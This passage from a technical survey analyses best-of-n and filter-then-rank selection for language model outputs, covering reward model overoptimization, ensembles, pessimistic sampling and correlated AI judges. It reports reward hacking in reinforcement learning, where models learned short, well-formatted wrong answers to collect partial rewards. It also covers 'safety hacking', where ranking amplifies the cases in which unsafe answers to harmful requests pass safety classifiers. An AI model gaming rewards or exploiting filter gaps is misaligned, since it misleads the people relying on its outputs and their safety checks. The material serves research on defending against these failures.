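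The researchers compared SITAlign with multi-objective decoding, which combines several objectives with fixed weights. They set SITAlign's threshold so that its answers would win or tie against a baseline model's on harmlessness half of the time. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness exceeded multi-objective decoding's by 22.3%, but multi-objective decoding did better on harmlessness. The two methods may therefore have reached different points on a similar front, and a larger weight on helpfulness in multi-objective decoding might have closed some of the helpfulness gap.

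Raising SITAlign's threshold made answers less helpful. It also made them more harmless at first, but that gain then leveled off, which supports the claim that a secondary score has diminishing value. This is only indirect evidence about best-of-n, which can only choose from a pool of complete answers written by the reference model. SITAlign builds each answer token by token, so it can produce answers that would rarely appear in that pool.

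## Overoptimization of the ranking score among answers that pass

A filter can delay overoptimization, prevent it or do nothing to stop it, depending on which answers it removes. Filtering leaves fewer candidates to rank, so errors in the ranking score have less influence. But if the filter mostly passes answers that the ranking score overrates, this protection disappears. We assume for now that the filter is always right about what it measures, so only the ranking score can be wrong.

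### How true quality changes with the size of the pool

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then used the smaller models to select answers by best-of-n and tracked the gold score of the selected answers.

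Measured from the average for unselected answers, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

In this formula, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000.

The slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 147 candidates. Lowering β to 0.2 moves it to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates. A slightly better reward model can therefore make a much larger pool worthwhile. In the experiments, β fell steadily as the reward models grew. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models barely did better than chance.

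Random noise alone can't explain the decline. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. An answer that scores x points above average then has an expected quality of

x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

above average. If the variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. The gain is smaller than the score suggests, but quality never falls as the score rises.

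Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen optimized models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. Their setup can't detect errors the gold model makes about what people want.

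### When a decline is inevitable

An inaccurate score doesn't always make best-of-n worse as the pool grows. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is wrong by the same amount for every answer. The error doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n works as well as it would with a perfect score.

What matters is which answers the score gets wrong. Let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at rank u on the ranking score, where u runs from 0 to 1. Since the winner's rank has density n·u^(n−1), the average true quality of best-of-n is

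∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · q(u) du.

As n grows, the selected answer comes from closer to the top of the ranking, and average quality approaches q(1), the average quality of the highest-scoring answers. If q(1) is lower than the average quality at some smaller n, average quality must eventually fall as n increases.

In an invented example, true quality equals u up to the 95th percentile, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the top. The score misjudges only one answer in 20, but the best pool size is just six:

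| Candidates | 1 | 6 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true quality | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways average quality can change as n grows: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They say no other curve is possible if true quality is bounded, but that is too general. Suppose quality is 1 for ranks between 0.4 and 0.6 and again above 0.99, and 0 everywhere else. Average quality is then 0.21 with one candidate, 0.22 with two, 0.09 with eight and 0.63 with 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The claim holds for best-of-n if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it.

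Their method for choosing n, HedgeTune, relies on there being a single peak. The developer collects true-quality ratings for a sample of answers, perhaps from a model too expensive for everyday use, and converts the ranking scores to percentiles. HedgeTune then finds the n at which adding candidates stops helping, by solving

∫₀¹ q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

In the invented example, the solution is 6. Real quality curves may have more than one peak, so a few much larger and smaller pools are also worth checking.

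Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with a ranking score they had deliberately made misleading for the highest-scoring answers. Quality rose and then fell as n grew, and HedgeTune located the peak. In a second experiment, they used small reward models trained on preferences from a gold model, with 800 prompts and 12,600 answers per prompt, and showed that an ordinary search over settings can also find a good n. For some of these reward models, any selection made the answers worse, so the best choice was a single unselected answer.

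### Coverage and pessimism

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how much best-of-n can lose because of errors in its score. The bound depends on the reward model's typical error and on coverage. The typical error, ε, is the square root of the reward model's mean squared error over the reference model's answers. Coverage describes how readily the reference model π₀ produces answers as good as those of some better target policy π*. They measure it with C, the average of π*(y)/π₀(y) over the target policy's answers, where a larger C means worse coverage. If the target policy draws its answers evenly from the best 2% of the reference model's, C is 50.

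Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average quality of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most

R_max · C/n + ε · √n,

where R_max is the highest possible reward. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as before. The mean squared error among the selected answers can therefore be n times as large, and the typical error √n times as large. If ε is 0.1, the second term is 0.4 with 16 candidates and 0.8 with 64. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss really does grow like this.

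Even with the ideal n, best-of-n can do worse than the best possible method. Huang and colleagues prove that, for fixed coverage, the best guarantee any method can give is a loss proportional to the reward model's error, ε. For best-of-n the loss can be proportional to ε^(2/3), so reducing the error 1,000-fold might reduce the loss only 100-fold. Best-of-n does nearly as well as the best method when the target policy makes no answer much more likely than the reference model does.

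Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, aims to return each answer with probability

π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where β sets how cautious the method is and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. To apply it, the system samples a pool and finds the λ for which the second factor averages 1. It then goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to that factor. Suppose four candidates score 1, 2, 3 and 6. With β = 1, λ is 2.5, so the two lowest-scoring answers are never returned and the other two have probabilities of 12.5% and 87.5%. With β = 4, λ is −1 and the probabilities are 13%, 19%, 25% and 44%.

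This rule makes any answer at most about R_max/β times as likely as it was before, however large the pool. Adding candidates brings the system closer to the intended probabilities without amplifying errors further. Quality can still fall as n grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with up to 8,192 candidates from a small language model. With their weakest reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with single answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With their strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. In many comparisons the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, even though they reported the pessimistic method at its best β. The pessimistic method's advantage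 seems to be largest when the reward model is poor.

### What the filter removes

The bound for best-of-n also applies to filter-then-rank, with the passing answers as the reference distribution. If a share p of answers passes, about np remain to be ranked, which reduces the √n in the second term to √(np). But if every answer with a large ranking-score error passes, the mean squared error among passing answers is up to 1/p times as large as among all answers, so ε grows by a factor of up to 1/√p. In the worst case, these two changes cancel, leaving ε·√n, and the filter gives no protection against overoptimization.

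How well a filter works depends on how it treats the answers that the ranking score overrates. The next table uses the earlier invented example, in which the score misjudges the top 5% of answers. Each filter passes a quarter of all answers, chosen at random except for how it treats the overrated ones. The table omits pools in which no answer passes.

| Filter | Quality at n = 16 | n = 64 | n = 256 |
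|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Removes all overrated answers | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Unrelated to the ranking score's errors | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Passes all overrated answers | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

A length cap can remove answers that the ranking score overrates. If longer answers are better only up to 500 words but the score keeps rising with length beyond that, a 500-word cap removes the overrated answers, and more candidates keep improving the result. If the score also overrates length below 500 words, the cap only limits the overrating, and large pools will tend to yield answers just under 500 words.

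A spelling check probably has little to do with the ranking score's errors. Such a filter delays the decline in quality by leaving fewer answers to rank. With 64 candidates, about 16 pass, and quality is the same as for best-of-16 without a filter. The filter does not raise peak quality, which is 0.71 with about 28 candidates, compared with 0.72 with six unfiltered ones. A developer could limit the decline equally well, with less compute, by sampling fewer answers.

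An accurate filter can also favor overrated answers. Suppose the ranking score overrates answers with many references, and the filter requires at least three references. The filter counts references correctly, but it passes the answers that the ranking score is most likely to overrate. If the pool contains any overrated answer, the winner is the same as without the filter. If it doesn't, the filter leaves fewer good answers to choose from, which is why quality at n = 16 is lower than with no filter.

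Adding or changing a filter therefore changes the best pool size. A developer who uses HedgeTune should set the filter first, then collect true-quality ratings for answers that pass it.

### When the filter and the ranking score overlap

The filter score and the ranking score often both reflect true quality. A filter for factual accuracy, for example, also tends to remove answers that are poor in other ways. This raises the average quality of the remaining answers but makes the ranking score less informative about them.

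Suppose true quality v is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The ranking score is r = v + a and the filter score is s = v + b, where a and b are independent normal variables, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The filter passes answers with s above its median, 0.

Since s has variance 2, its average among passing answers is √2 · √(2/π) = 1.13. Half of any difference in s reflects quality, so the average v among passing answers is 0.56.

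To find how much quality each point of ranking score brings, we need the variance of v among the answers that pass. Knowing s exactly would leave v with a variance of 0.5. The remaining differences in s among passing answers have variance 2 · (1 − 2/π) = 0.73, and add a quarter of that, 0.18. So v has variance 0.68 after filtering, down from 1. The noise in r still has variance 1, because the filter knows nothing about it. The average gain in v per point of r is therefore

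0.68 / (0.68 + 1) = 0.41,

compared with 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 before filtering.

The drop is smaller at high ranking scores. Compared with all answers that have the same score, those that pass the filter are on average 0.33 better at r = 0, 0.15 better at r = 2, and 0.05 better at r = 4. The difference shrinks because answers with a very high ranking score usually pass anyway, so the gain per point of r returns toward 0.50 at the top of the range.

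Numerical integration gives the results for 16 candidates:

| Rule | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| Random answer that passes the filter | 0.56 |
| Rank by r, no filter | 1.25 |
| Filter on s, rank by r | 1.32 |
| Rank by r + s | 1.44 |

The filter helps, but it adds less than the 0.56 it gains on its own. The sum does better because it uses the exact value of s, while the filter uses only whether s is above the median. If a and b were the same error rather than independent errors, r and s would be identical, and neither the filter nor the sum would improve on ranking by r. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons may be close to this case.

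### Overoptimization of a sum

Adding two scores averages out their errors if the errors are small and independent, but a large error can decide which answer wins. If a safety model overrates an answer by ten points, the answer's plain sum also rises by ten points. If the safety score is used only as a filter, the same error can get the answer accepted but can't improve its rank among the answers that pass.

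A sum can also favor bad answers when every score is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 points. Its average accuracy on three standard tests fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after. When Yuan and colleagues adjusted the weights during training to favor whichever reward was lagging, accuracy rose to 60.7%, though the model followed the format less often than with fixed weights.

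Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, found the same failure with only two rewards, one for correctness and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. A model with four billion parameters trained on correctness alone solved 63% of problems at least once in four attempts. When trained on the sum of the two rewards, it solved only 22%, and its answers averaged nine tokens and were little more than guesses.

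Their remedy resembles a filter. A correct and brief answer gets 1 point, a correct but long one gets 0.5, and a wrong answer of any length gets 0. With these rewards, the model succeeded 58% of the time, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. When only answers that were both correct and brief got credit, success again fell to 22%, so the partial credit for correct but long answers seems to matter.

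Both studies used reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to stop producing correct answers. Best-of-n always draws from the same reference model. Suppose 2% of that model's answers are correct and brief, 30% are correct but long, 30% are brief but wrong, and the rest are neither. If the system adds the two rewards, worth one point each, and breaks ties at random, it returns a correct answer 64% of the time with 16 candidates and 86% of the time with 64. The rate rises because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that is both correct and brief. Adding the rewards is still a poor rule here, since filtering for correctness and then ranking by brevity returns a correct answer 99.8% of the time with 16 candidates.

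In this example, giving correctness slightly more weight would be enough to make every correct answer outrank every wrong one. Li and colleagues found that weighting correctness more heavily was unreliable in reinforcement learning. They trained a smaller model with one reward for correct answers and another for answers that were negative numbers. Even with 90% of the weight on correctness, the model learned to give negative answers almost every time. Their algorithm compares each answer's reward with those of other answers sampled for the same prompt and rescales the differences. When none of those answers is correct, the rescaling gives the reward for negative numbers its full effect, however small its weight. Best-of-n has no such step, so these results don't show that selecting answers by a weighted sum would fail in the same way.

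### Capping a score where it stops being useful

A developer can also cap the score instead of limiting n. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this for reinforcement learning in 2023. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the method keeps the trained model from pushing each reward model's score past the point where that score is useful. Li and colleagues tested a version of it with correctness and brevity, and it did no better than the plain sum. That test was unfavorable to caps because the brevity reward was accurate over its whole range.

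In best-of-n, a cap can make all scores above a chosen level equal. This does no harm if quality levels off there. If quality falls instead, the overrated answers remain in the pool and tie for first place. In the invented example, capping the score at its 95th percentile raises average quality with 64 candidates from 0.28 to 0.49. Rejecting every answer above that percentile raises it to 0.93, but would be a serious mistake if those answers were the best.

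### Taking the lowest of several scores

A developer can train several reward models and rank answers by the lowest score any of them gives. Suppose five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, and all five score another answer 3. The first answer has the higher average, 3.4 against 3, but only because of one model. Ranking by the minimum selects the second answer.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models, each with 44 million parameters. The models were trained on the same data, but in different orders and with different random starting values for the scoring layer. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with seven billion parameters to supply the preferences and evaluate the results. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the preferences to imitate disagreement among human judges.

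No overoptimization appeared in pools of up to 12,500 candidates when they were ranked by the minimum of the five reward models' scores. At that size, the gold score was about 30% higher than the average for single reward models, and about 75% higher when the training preferences contained errors. Subtracting a multiple of the variance among the five scores from their mean worked about as well. The plain mean did overoptimize when the preferences contained errors, because one model that scores a candidate far too high can still raise the mean.

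Taking the minimum helps only if at least one model avoids the mistake. Dai and colleagues, citing earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, warn that all the models in an ensemble may overrate the same unfamiliar answers. They also measured how often a reward model agreed with the gold model, calling an answer unfamiliar if it contained a token that the reward model's training data did not support at that point in the text. The reward model agreed 75.9% of the time when comparing familiar answers but only 58.1% of the time with unfamiliar ones, which is not far above chance.

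### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower an answer's score according to how unfamiliar it is. They train a small network on ordinary answers from the reference model to predict the reward model's internal representation of each one. The network predicts well for answers like those it has seen and badly for unusual ones, so its squared error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The system then selects the answer with the highest value of

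r(y) − λ · (prediction error for y).

On GSM8K, with 512 candidates from a three-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 81.1% with this penalty and 71.5% without it. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates. The penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak to 82.6%.

Yu and colleagues also tested the same network, trained only on GSM8K, on two other problem sets. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates.

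| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two new sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was evidently misleading in pools of this size, so the results are better evidence that caution helps with a poor score than that it helps with a good one. A penalty on unfamiliarity also lowers the ranking of answers that are unusual because they are exceptionally good. This may do little harm on tests with one correct final answer, but it could matter more in creative writing.

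The prediction error could also serve as a filter score, so that the reward model ranks only sufficiently familiar answers. If the ranking score overrates mainly unfamiliar answers, this filter would remove them and allow larger pools. Choosing the threshold would still require true-quality ratings, because familiarity alone does not show where the ranking score becomes unreliable.

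## How ranking amplifies the filter's errors

Ranking can make a filter's rare mistakes common among the selected answers. If the answers that a filter wrongly accepts tend to have high ranking scores, one of them is more likely to be selected as the pool grows. A filter that looks accurate in tests on single answers may then give little protection in a large pool.

Suppose one in 100 of the reference model's answers has a dangerous flaw, and every flawed answer gets a higher ranking score than every sound one. The filter rejects 90% of the flawed answers, so one in 1,000 of the model's answers is a false acceptance, meaning a flawed answer that passes the filter. The system returns a flawed answer whenever the pool of n answers contains at least one false acceptance, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

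| Candidates | No filter | Filter rejects 90% of flawed answers | Filter rejects 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% | 9.5% |

A filter that rejects 90% of flawed answers lets the developer use a pool ten times as large at the same risk, but the risk still rises as the pool grows. If the system picked at random among the accepted answers instead of ranking them, only about one returned answer in 1,000 would be flawed, however large the pool.

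### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues use the term "safety hacking" for returning an unsafe answer that passes the safety filter. They separate two causes. Contamination is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, and amplification is how much more often the ranking selects these unsafe answers than a random pick would. In the example, contamination is about 0.1%, and amplification with 100 candidates is more than 90-fold.

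Real ranking scores rarely put every unsafe answer above every safe one, so the outcome depends on which group has more answers at the top of the range. For any cutoff t, let a(t) be the probability that a single answer from the reference model is safe, passes the filter and has a ranking score above t. Let b(t) be the same probability for an unsafe answer. Wachi and colleagues prove that filter-then-rank returns an unsafe answer with a probability of at least

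(1 − a(t))ⁿ − (1 − a(t) − b(t))ⁿ

and at most

1 − (1 − b(t))ⁿ + (1 − a(t) − b(t))ⁿ.

The first term of the lower bound is the chance that no safe accepted answer in the pool scores above t. We subtract the chance that no accepted answer scores above t. The difference is the chance that only unsafe accepted answers score above t, in which case an unsafe answer wins. The upper bound is one minus the chance that only safe accepted answers score above t. Both bounds hold for every cutoff t, so one can try many values and keep the tightest bounds.

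The expected numbers of answers above the cutoff, n·a(t) and n·b(t), give a quicker check. If a pool contains on average 0.1 safe accepted answers and three unsafe accepted answers above t, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 85% of the time. If the averages are five safe and 0.01 unsafe, it returns an unsafe answer less than 2% of the time.

### When an unsafe choice becomes certain

As n grows, the chance of an unsafe choice approaches 100% if there are cutoffs t_n for which

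n·a(t_n) → 0 and n·b(t_n) → ∞.

For any nonzero level of contamination, however low, the expected number of safe answers at these cutoffs shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit.

The system can return an unsafe answer most of the time even when the filter and the ranking model both have tiny average errors. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a model that has only two possible answers. Suppose it gives the unsafe one once in 10,000 times. The filter correctly rates the safe answer 1, but it rates the unsafe one 0.8, just enough to pass, instead of 0. Its root mean squared error is 0.8 · √0.0001, or 0.008. The ranking model overrates the unsafe answer by one point, which puts it first, and its root mean squared error is 0.01. The system therefore returns the unsafe answer whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 63% of the time with 10,000 candidates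 and 95% of the time with 30,000.

In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. True quality was 0.8 for the safe accepted answers and 0.2 for the unsafe ones. The ranking score added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. With one candidate, 2.3% of the accepted answers were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, the system returned an unsafe answer 99.96% of the time, and average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Picking at random among the accepted answers kept the unsafe rate near 2.3%.

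About one answer in 1,650 is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above 1.75, compared with one in 2.5 million for safe answers. With 8,192 candidates, this cutoff gives a lower bound of 99% on the probability that the selected answer is unsafe. Numerical integration puts that probability at about 10% with 64 candidates and 70% with 1,024.

The result depends on unsafe answers having noisier scores than safe ones. When Wachi and colleagues gave both groups the same noise, unsafe choices fell to zero by 32 candidates, because the unsafe answers then ranked lower. When the noise for the unsafe group had a standard deviation of 0.6, the system returned an unsafe answer 70% of the time at 8,192 candidates.

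If the ranking errors in both groups follow bell curves and true quality is bounded, any extra spread in the unsafe group makes the chance of an unsafe winner approach 100% as the number of accepted answers grows. But the number required may be impractically large. Suppose 1% of accepted answers are unsafe, the two groups have the same average ranking score, and the standard deviation is 1.1 for unsafe answers and 1.0 for safe ones. With 256 accepted answers, an unsafe one wins about 2% of the time. An unsafe winner becomes as likely as a safe one only with more than a trillion accepted answers. The theorem shows that low average error rates can't rule out amplification, but it doesn't show that amplification is large in the pools developers use.

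### A test with language models

To measure the effect in practice, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests and sampled 256 answers to each from a language model with seven billion parameters. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, keeping those it rated at least 95% likely to be safe. They ranked the remaining answers with a reward model called Beaver and used a separate classifier, from the HarmBench safety benchmark, to determine which answers were truly unsafe.

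Among prompts with at least one accepted answer, the share that received an unsafe answer rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the candidates, the filter's decisions and the safety labels the same. With Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%.

An unsafe answer can win either because only unsafe answers passed the filter or because it outscored all the safe ones that also passed. The last two columns of the table divide the unsafe choices at 256 candidates between these cases, with small differences due to rounding.

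| Filter and ranking model | Unsafe, 1 candidate | Unsafe, 256 candidates | Only unsafe answers passed | Unsafe answer outscored safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With one candidate, every unsafe choice is a case where no safe answer passed the filter. A larger pool almost always contains a safe accepted answer, which cuts these cases to 1.6% with either ranking model. The two models differ only in how often they rank an unsafe answer above the best safe one. Among Beaver's highest scores, unsafe answers were relatively more common than safe ones. The reverse was true for Skywork, so a larger pool helped. One likely reason is that Beaver comes from the Safe RLHF project, which trains its reward model on helpfulness and uses a separate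 cost model for safety. The answer that looks most helpful for a harmful request is often unsafe.

The last row comes from a rerun with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, in place of Llama Guard. The total rose by less than three points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points on the two figures, so the increase is weak evidence. The shift from one kind of failure to the other is much clearer. When both safe and unsafe answers had passed, an unsafe one ranked first 35% of the time. This implies both kinds passed on roughly 39% of prompts. On most of the other prompts, only safe answers passed, so the ranking could not select an unsafe one.

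Wachi and colleagues sampled every answer independently, so their results don't cover systems that revise an answer repeatedly to raise its score. They suspect such systems could amplify a filter's errors more strongly. They also relied on automated judges, and ranking could amplify the HarmBench classifier's mistakes as it does the filter's, for example by favoring harmless answers that the classifier wrongly labels unsafe. Human labels for the selected answers would help rule this out. All the prompts were harmful requests, and contamination on ordinary prompts is probably much lower.

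### Limiting the influence of the ranking

A developer can reduce amplification by limiting how much the ranking can raise any accepted answer's chance of winning. Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which applies the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues to the answers that pass the filter. The method first clips the ranking scores to a fixed range of width R. It then gives each accepted answer the weight w = max(0, (r − λ)/β). The weights average 1, so an answer with w = 3 is three times as likely to win as in a random pick.

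Let κ be the contamination. The difference between the chance of an unsafe choice and κ equals the covariance between w and a variable that is 1 for unsafe answers and 0 for safe ones. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

|P(unsafe) − κ| ≤ SD(w) · √(κ(1 − κ)).

For constrained pessimistic sampling, SD(w) is at most √(R/β), however many candidates the system samples. For ordinary ranking among m accepted answers, SD(w) is (m − 1)/√(2m − 1), which keeps growing with m. It is 2.7 for 16 answers and 11.3 for 256.

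In the simulation, κ is 2.5%, R is 4 and β is 1, so the chance of an unsafe choice is at most 34%. Because w can't exceed 1 + R/β = 5, a tighter limit is 5 · 2.5% = 12.5%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every pool size. A smaller β gives the ranking more influence, so it amplifies the filter's errors again. With β at 0.02, the rate was 15% with 8,192 candidates.

Sriraman and Block's rule of picking at random from the top-scoring answers has a similar guarantee when applied after a filter.

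These methods can't remove contamination. Constrained pessimistic sampling doesn't know which accepted answers are unsafe, so if 9% of them are, a cautious setting will return unsafe answers about 9% of the time. Only the filter can lower this figure. Wachi and colleagues prove that κ is at most

ε² / (τ² · p),

where ε is the filter's root mean squared error, τ its threshold and p the acceptance probability. The reason is that the filter must be wrong by at least τ about every unsafe answer that it accepts. With an error of 0.1, a threshold of 0.95 and 83% of answers passing, contamination is at most 1.3%.

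Constrained pessimistic sampling can also be less safe than plain filter-then-rank when the ranking model is good. With Skywork and 256 candidates, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for filter-then-rank. Skywork gave its highest scores mostly to safe answers, so limiting its influence discarded useful information. With Beaver, the cautious method stayed closer to the unsafe rate for a random pick. A developer who uses this method without knowing which kind of ranking model they have gets protection if the model is bad, but loses some safety if it is good.

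### False acceptances without a ranking score

More sampling can increase false acceptances even when the system doesn't rank at all. For a single prompt, a random pick among accepted answers is harmless in this respect. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that if a share c of answers is correct and accepted, and a share s is accepted in total, the system returns a correct answer with probability

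(c/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The second factor is the chance that at least one answer passes. The ratio c/s is the filter's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, and the filter accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The chance of success is 27% with one candidate, 58% with four and 66% with 16. More candidates can't raise it above 66%, because that is the filter's precision.

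Across many prompts, however, the precision changes. Suppose a filter accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model solves half the time, 5% of accepted answers are wrong, compared with 49% on a problem that it solves 5% of the time. The harder problem also needs about ten attempts before any answer passes, so a system with a larger budget accepts more answers to the problems on which the filter is least reliable.

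Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took before an automatic checker accepted an answer, then had human experts review a sample of the accepted answers.

| Attempts needed | Wrong, according to human experts | Wrong, according to the stricter of two AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% |
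| 5–8 | 49% | 24% |

The AI judges found the same trend but missed at least half of the errors in the hardest group. Their task was different from judging safety, but the result is a reason to be careful with measurements of false acceptance that rely on automated judges.

If wrong answers are harmful, it can be best to stop sampling early. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a limited set of tests, then checked the accepted programs with a much larger set. When they subtracted points for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if they subtracted nothing for computation. For weak models, the best number could be zero if the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one.

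### What a better filter or ranking model would change

A stricter threshold reduces contamination, but it also removes safe answers that could have won. In the opening example, halving the number of false acceptances would allow a pool twice as large. If unsafe answers don't always win, the effect depends on which high-ranking answers the threshold removes. Removing half of the high-scoring answers, safe and unsafe alike, has about the same effect as halving the pool. In the test by Wachi and colleagues, Llama Guard had rated every false acceptance at least 95% likely to be safe, so a stricter threshold would have to separate safe from unsafe answers within that range.

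The best threshold also depends on the size of the pool, because a large pool can lose some good answers and still have others left. Iyengar studied this with a coding agent's repairs to real software, using an AI judge as the filter and picking at random among the repairs it accepted. With one attempt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and there was no other attempt to fall back on. Iyengar's proposed method, which plans from a small labeled sample, used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

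Newer safety classifiers could help more than a change of threshold. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On harmful answers, Llama Guard 3 scored 65, while several newer models, including the paper's own, scored 81 to 82. F1 scores don't show how many unsafe answers would pass at a given threshold, or whether those answers would rank highly, so the gain in a large pool could be larger or smaller than the difference in F1 suggests.

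A filter's error rate can also change when the developer switches to another reference model. Iyengar found that the standard tests in a set of programming problems accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. If the filter gives a score, the developer can reset the threshold after switching. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter model than from an eight-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only nine did.

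A second filter that independently rejected 90% of the remaining flawed answers would raise the total rejected to 99%, and the pool could be ten times larger again. But AI judges often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

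*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

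The same correlation would make a second safety filter much less useful. Two independent filters that each miss 10% of flawed answers would both miss 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.39, they would both miss

0.1² + 0.39 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 4.5%.

The second filter would then allow a pool only 2.2 times larger, instead of ten times. Safety classifiers may resemble each other more or less than Kohli's judges do, so a developer should measure how many of the first filter's false acceptances the second one rejects. A different kind of check, such as running code or looking up a fact, is more likely to catch these errors than another language model is.

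More votes can make a filter less precise. On a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Replacing one call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct answers by only 3%, and the system's success rate barely changed. On difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates.

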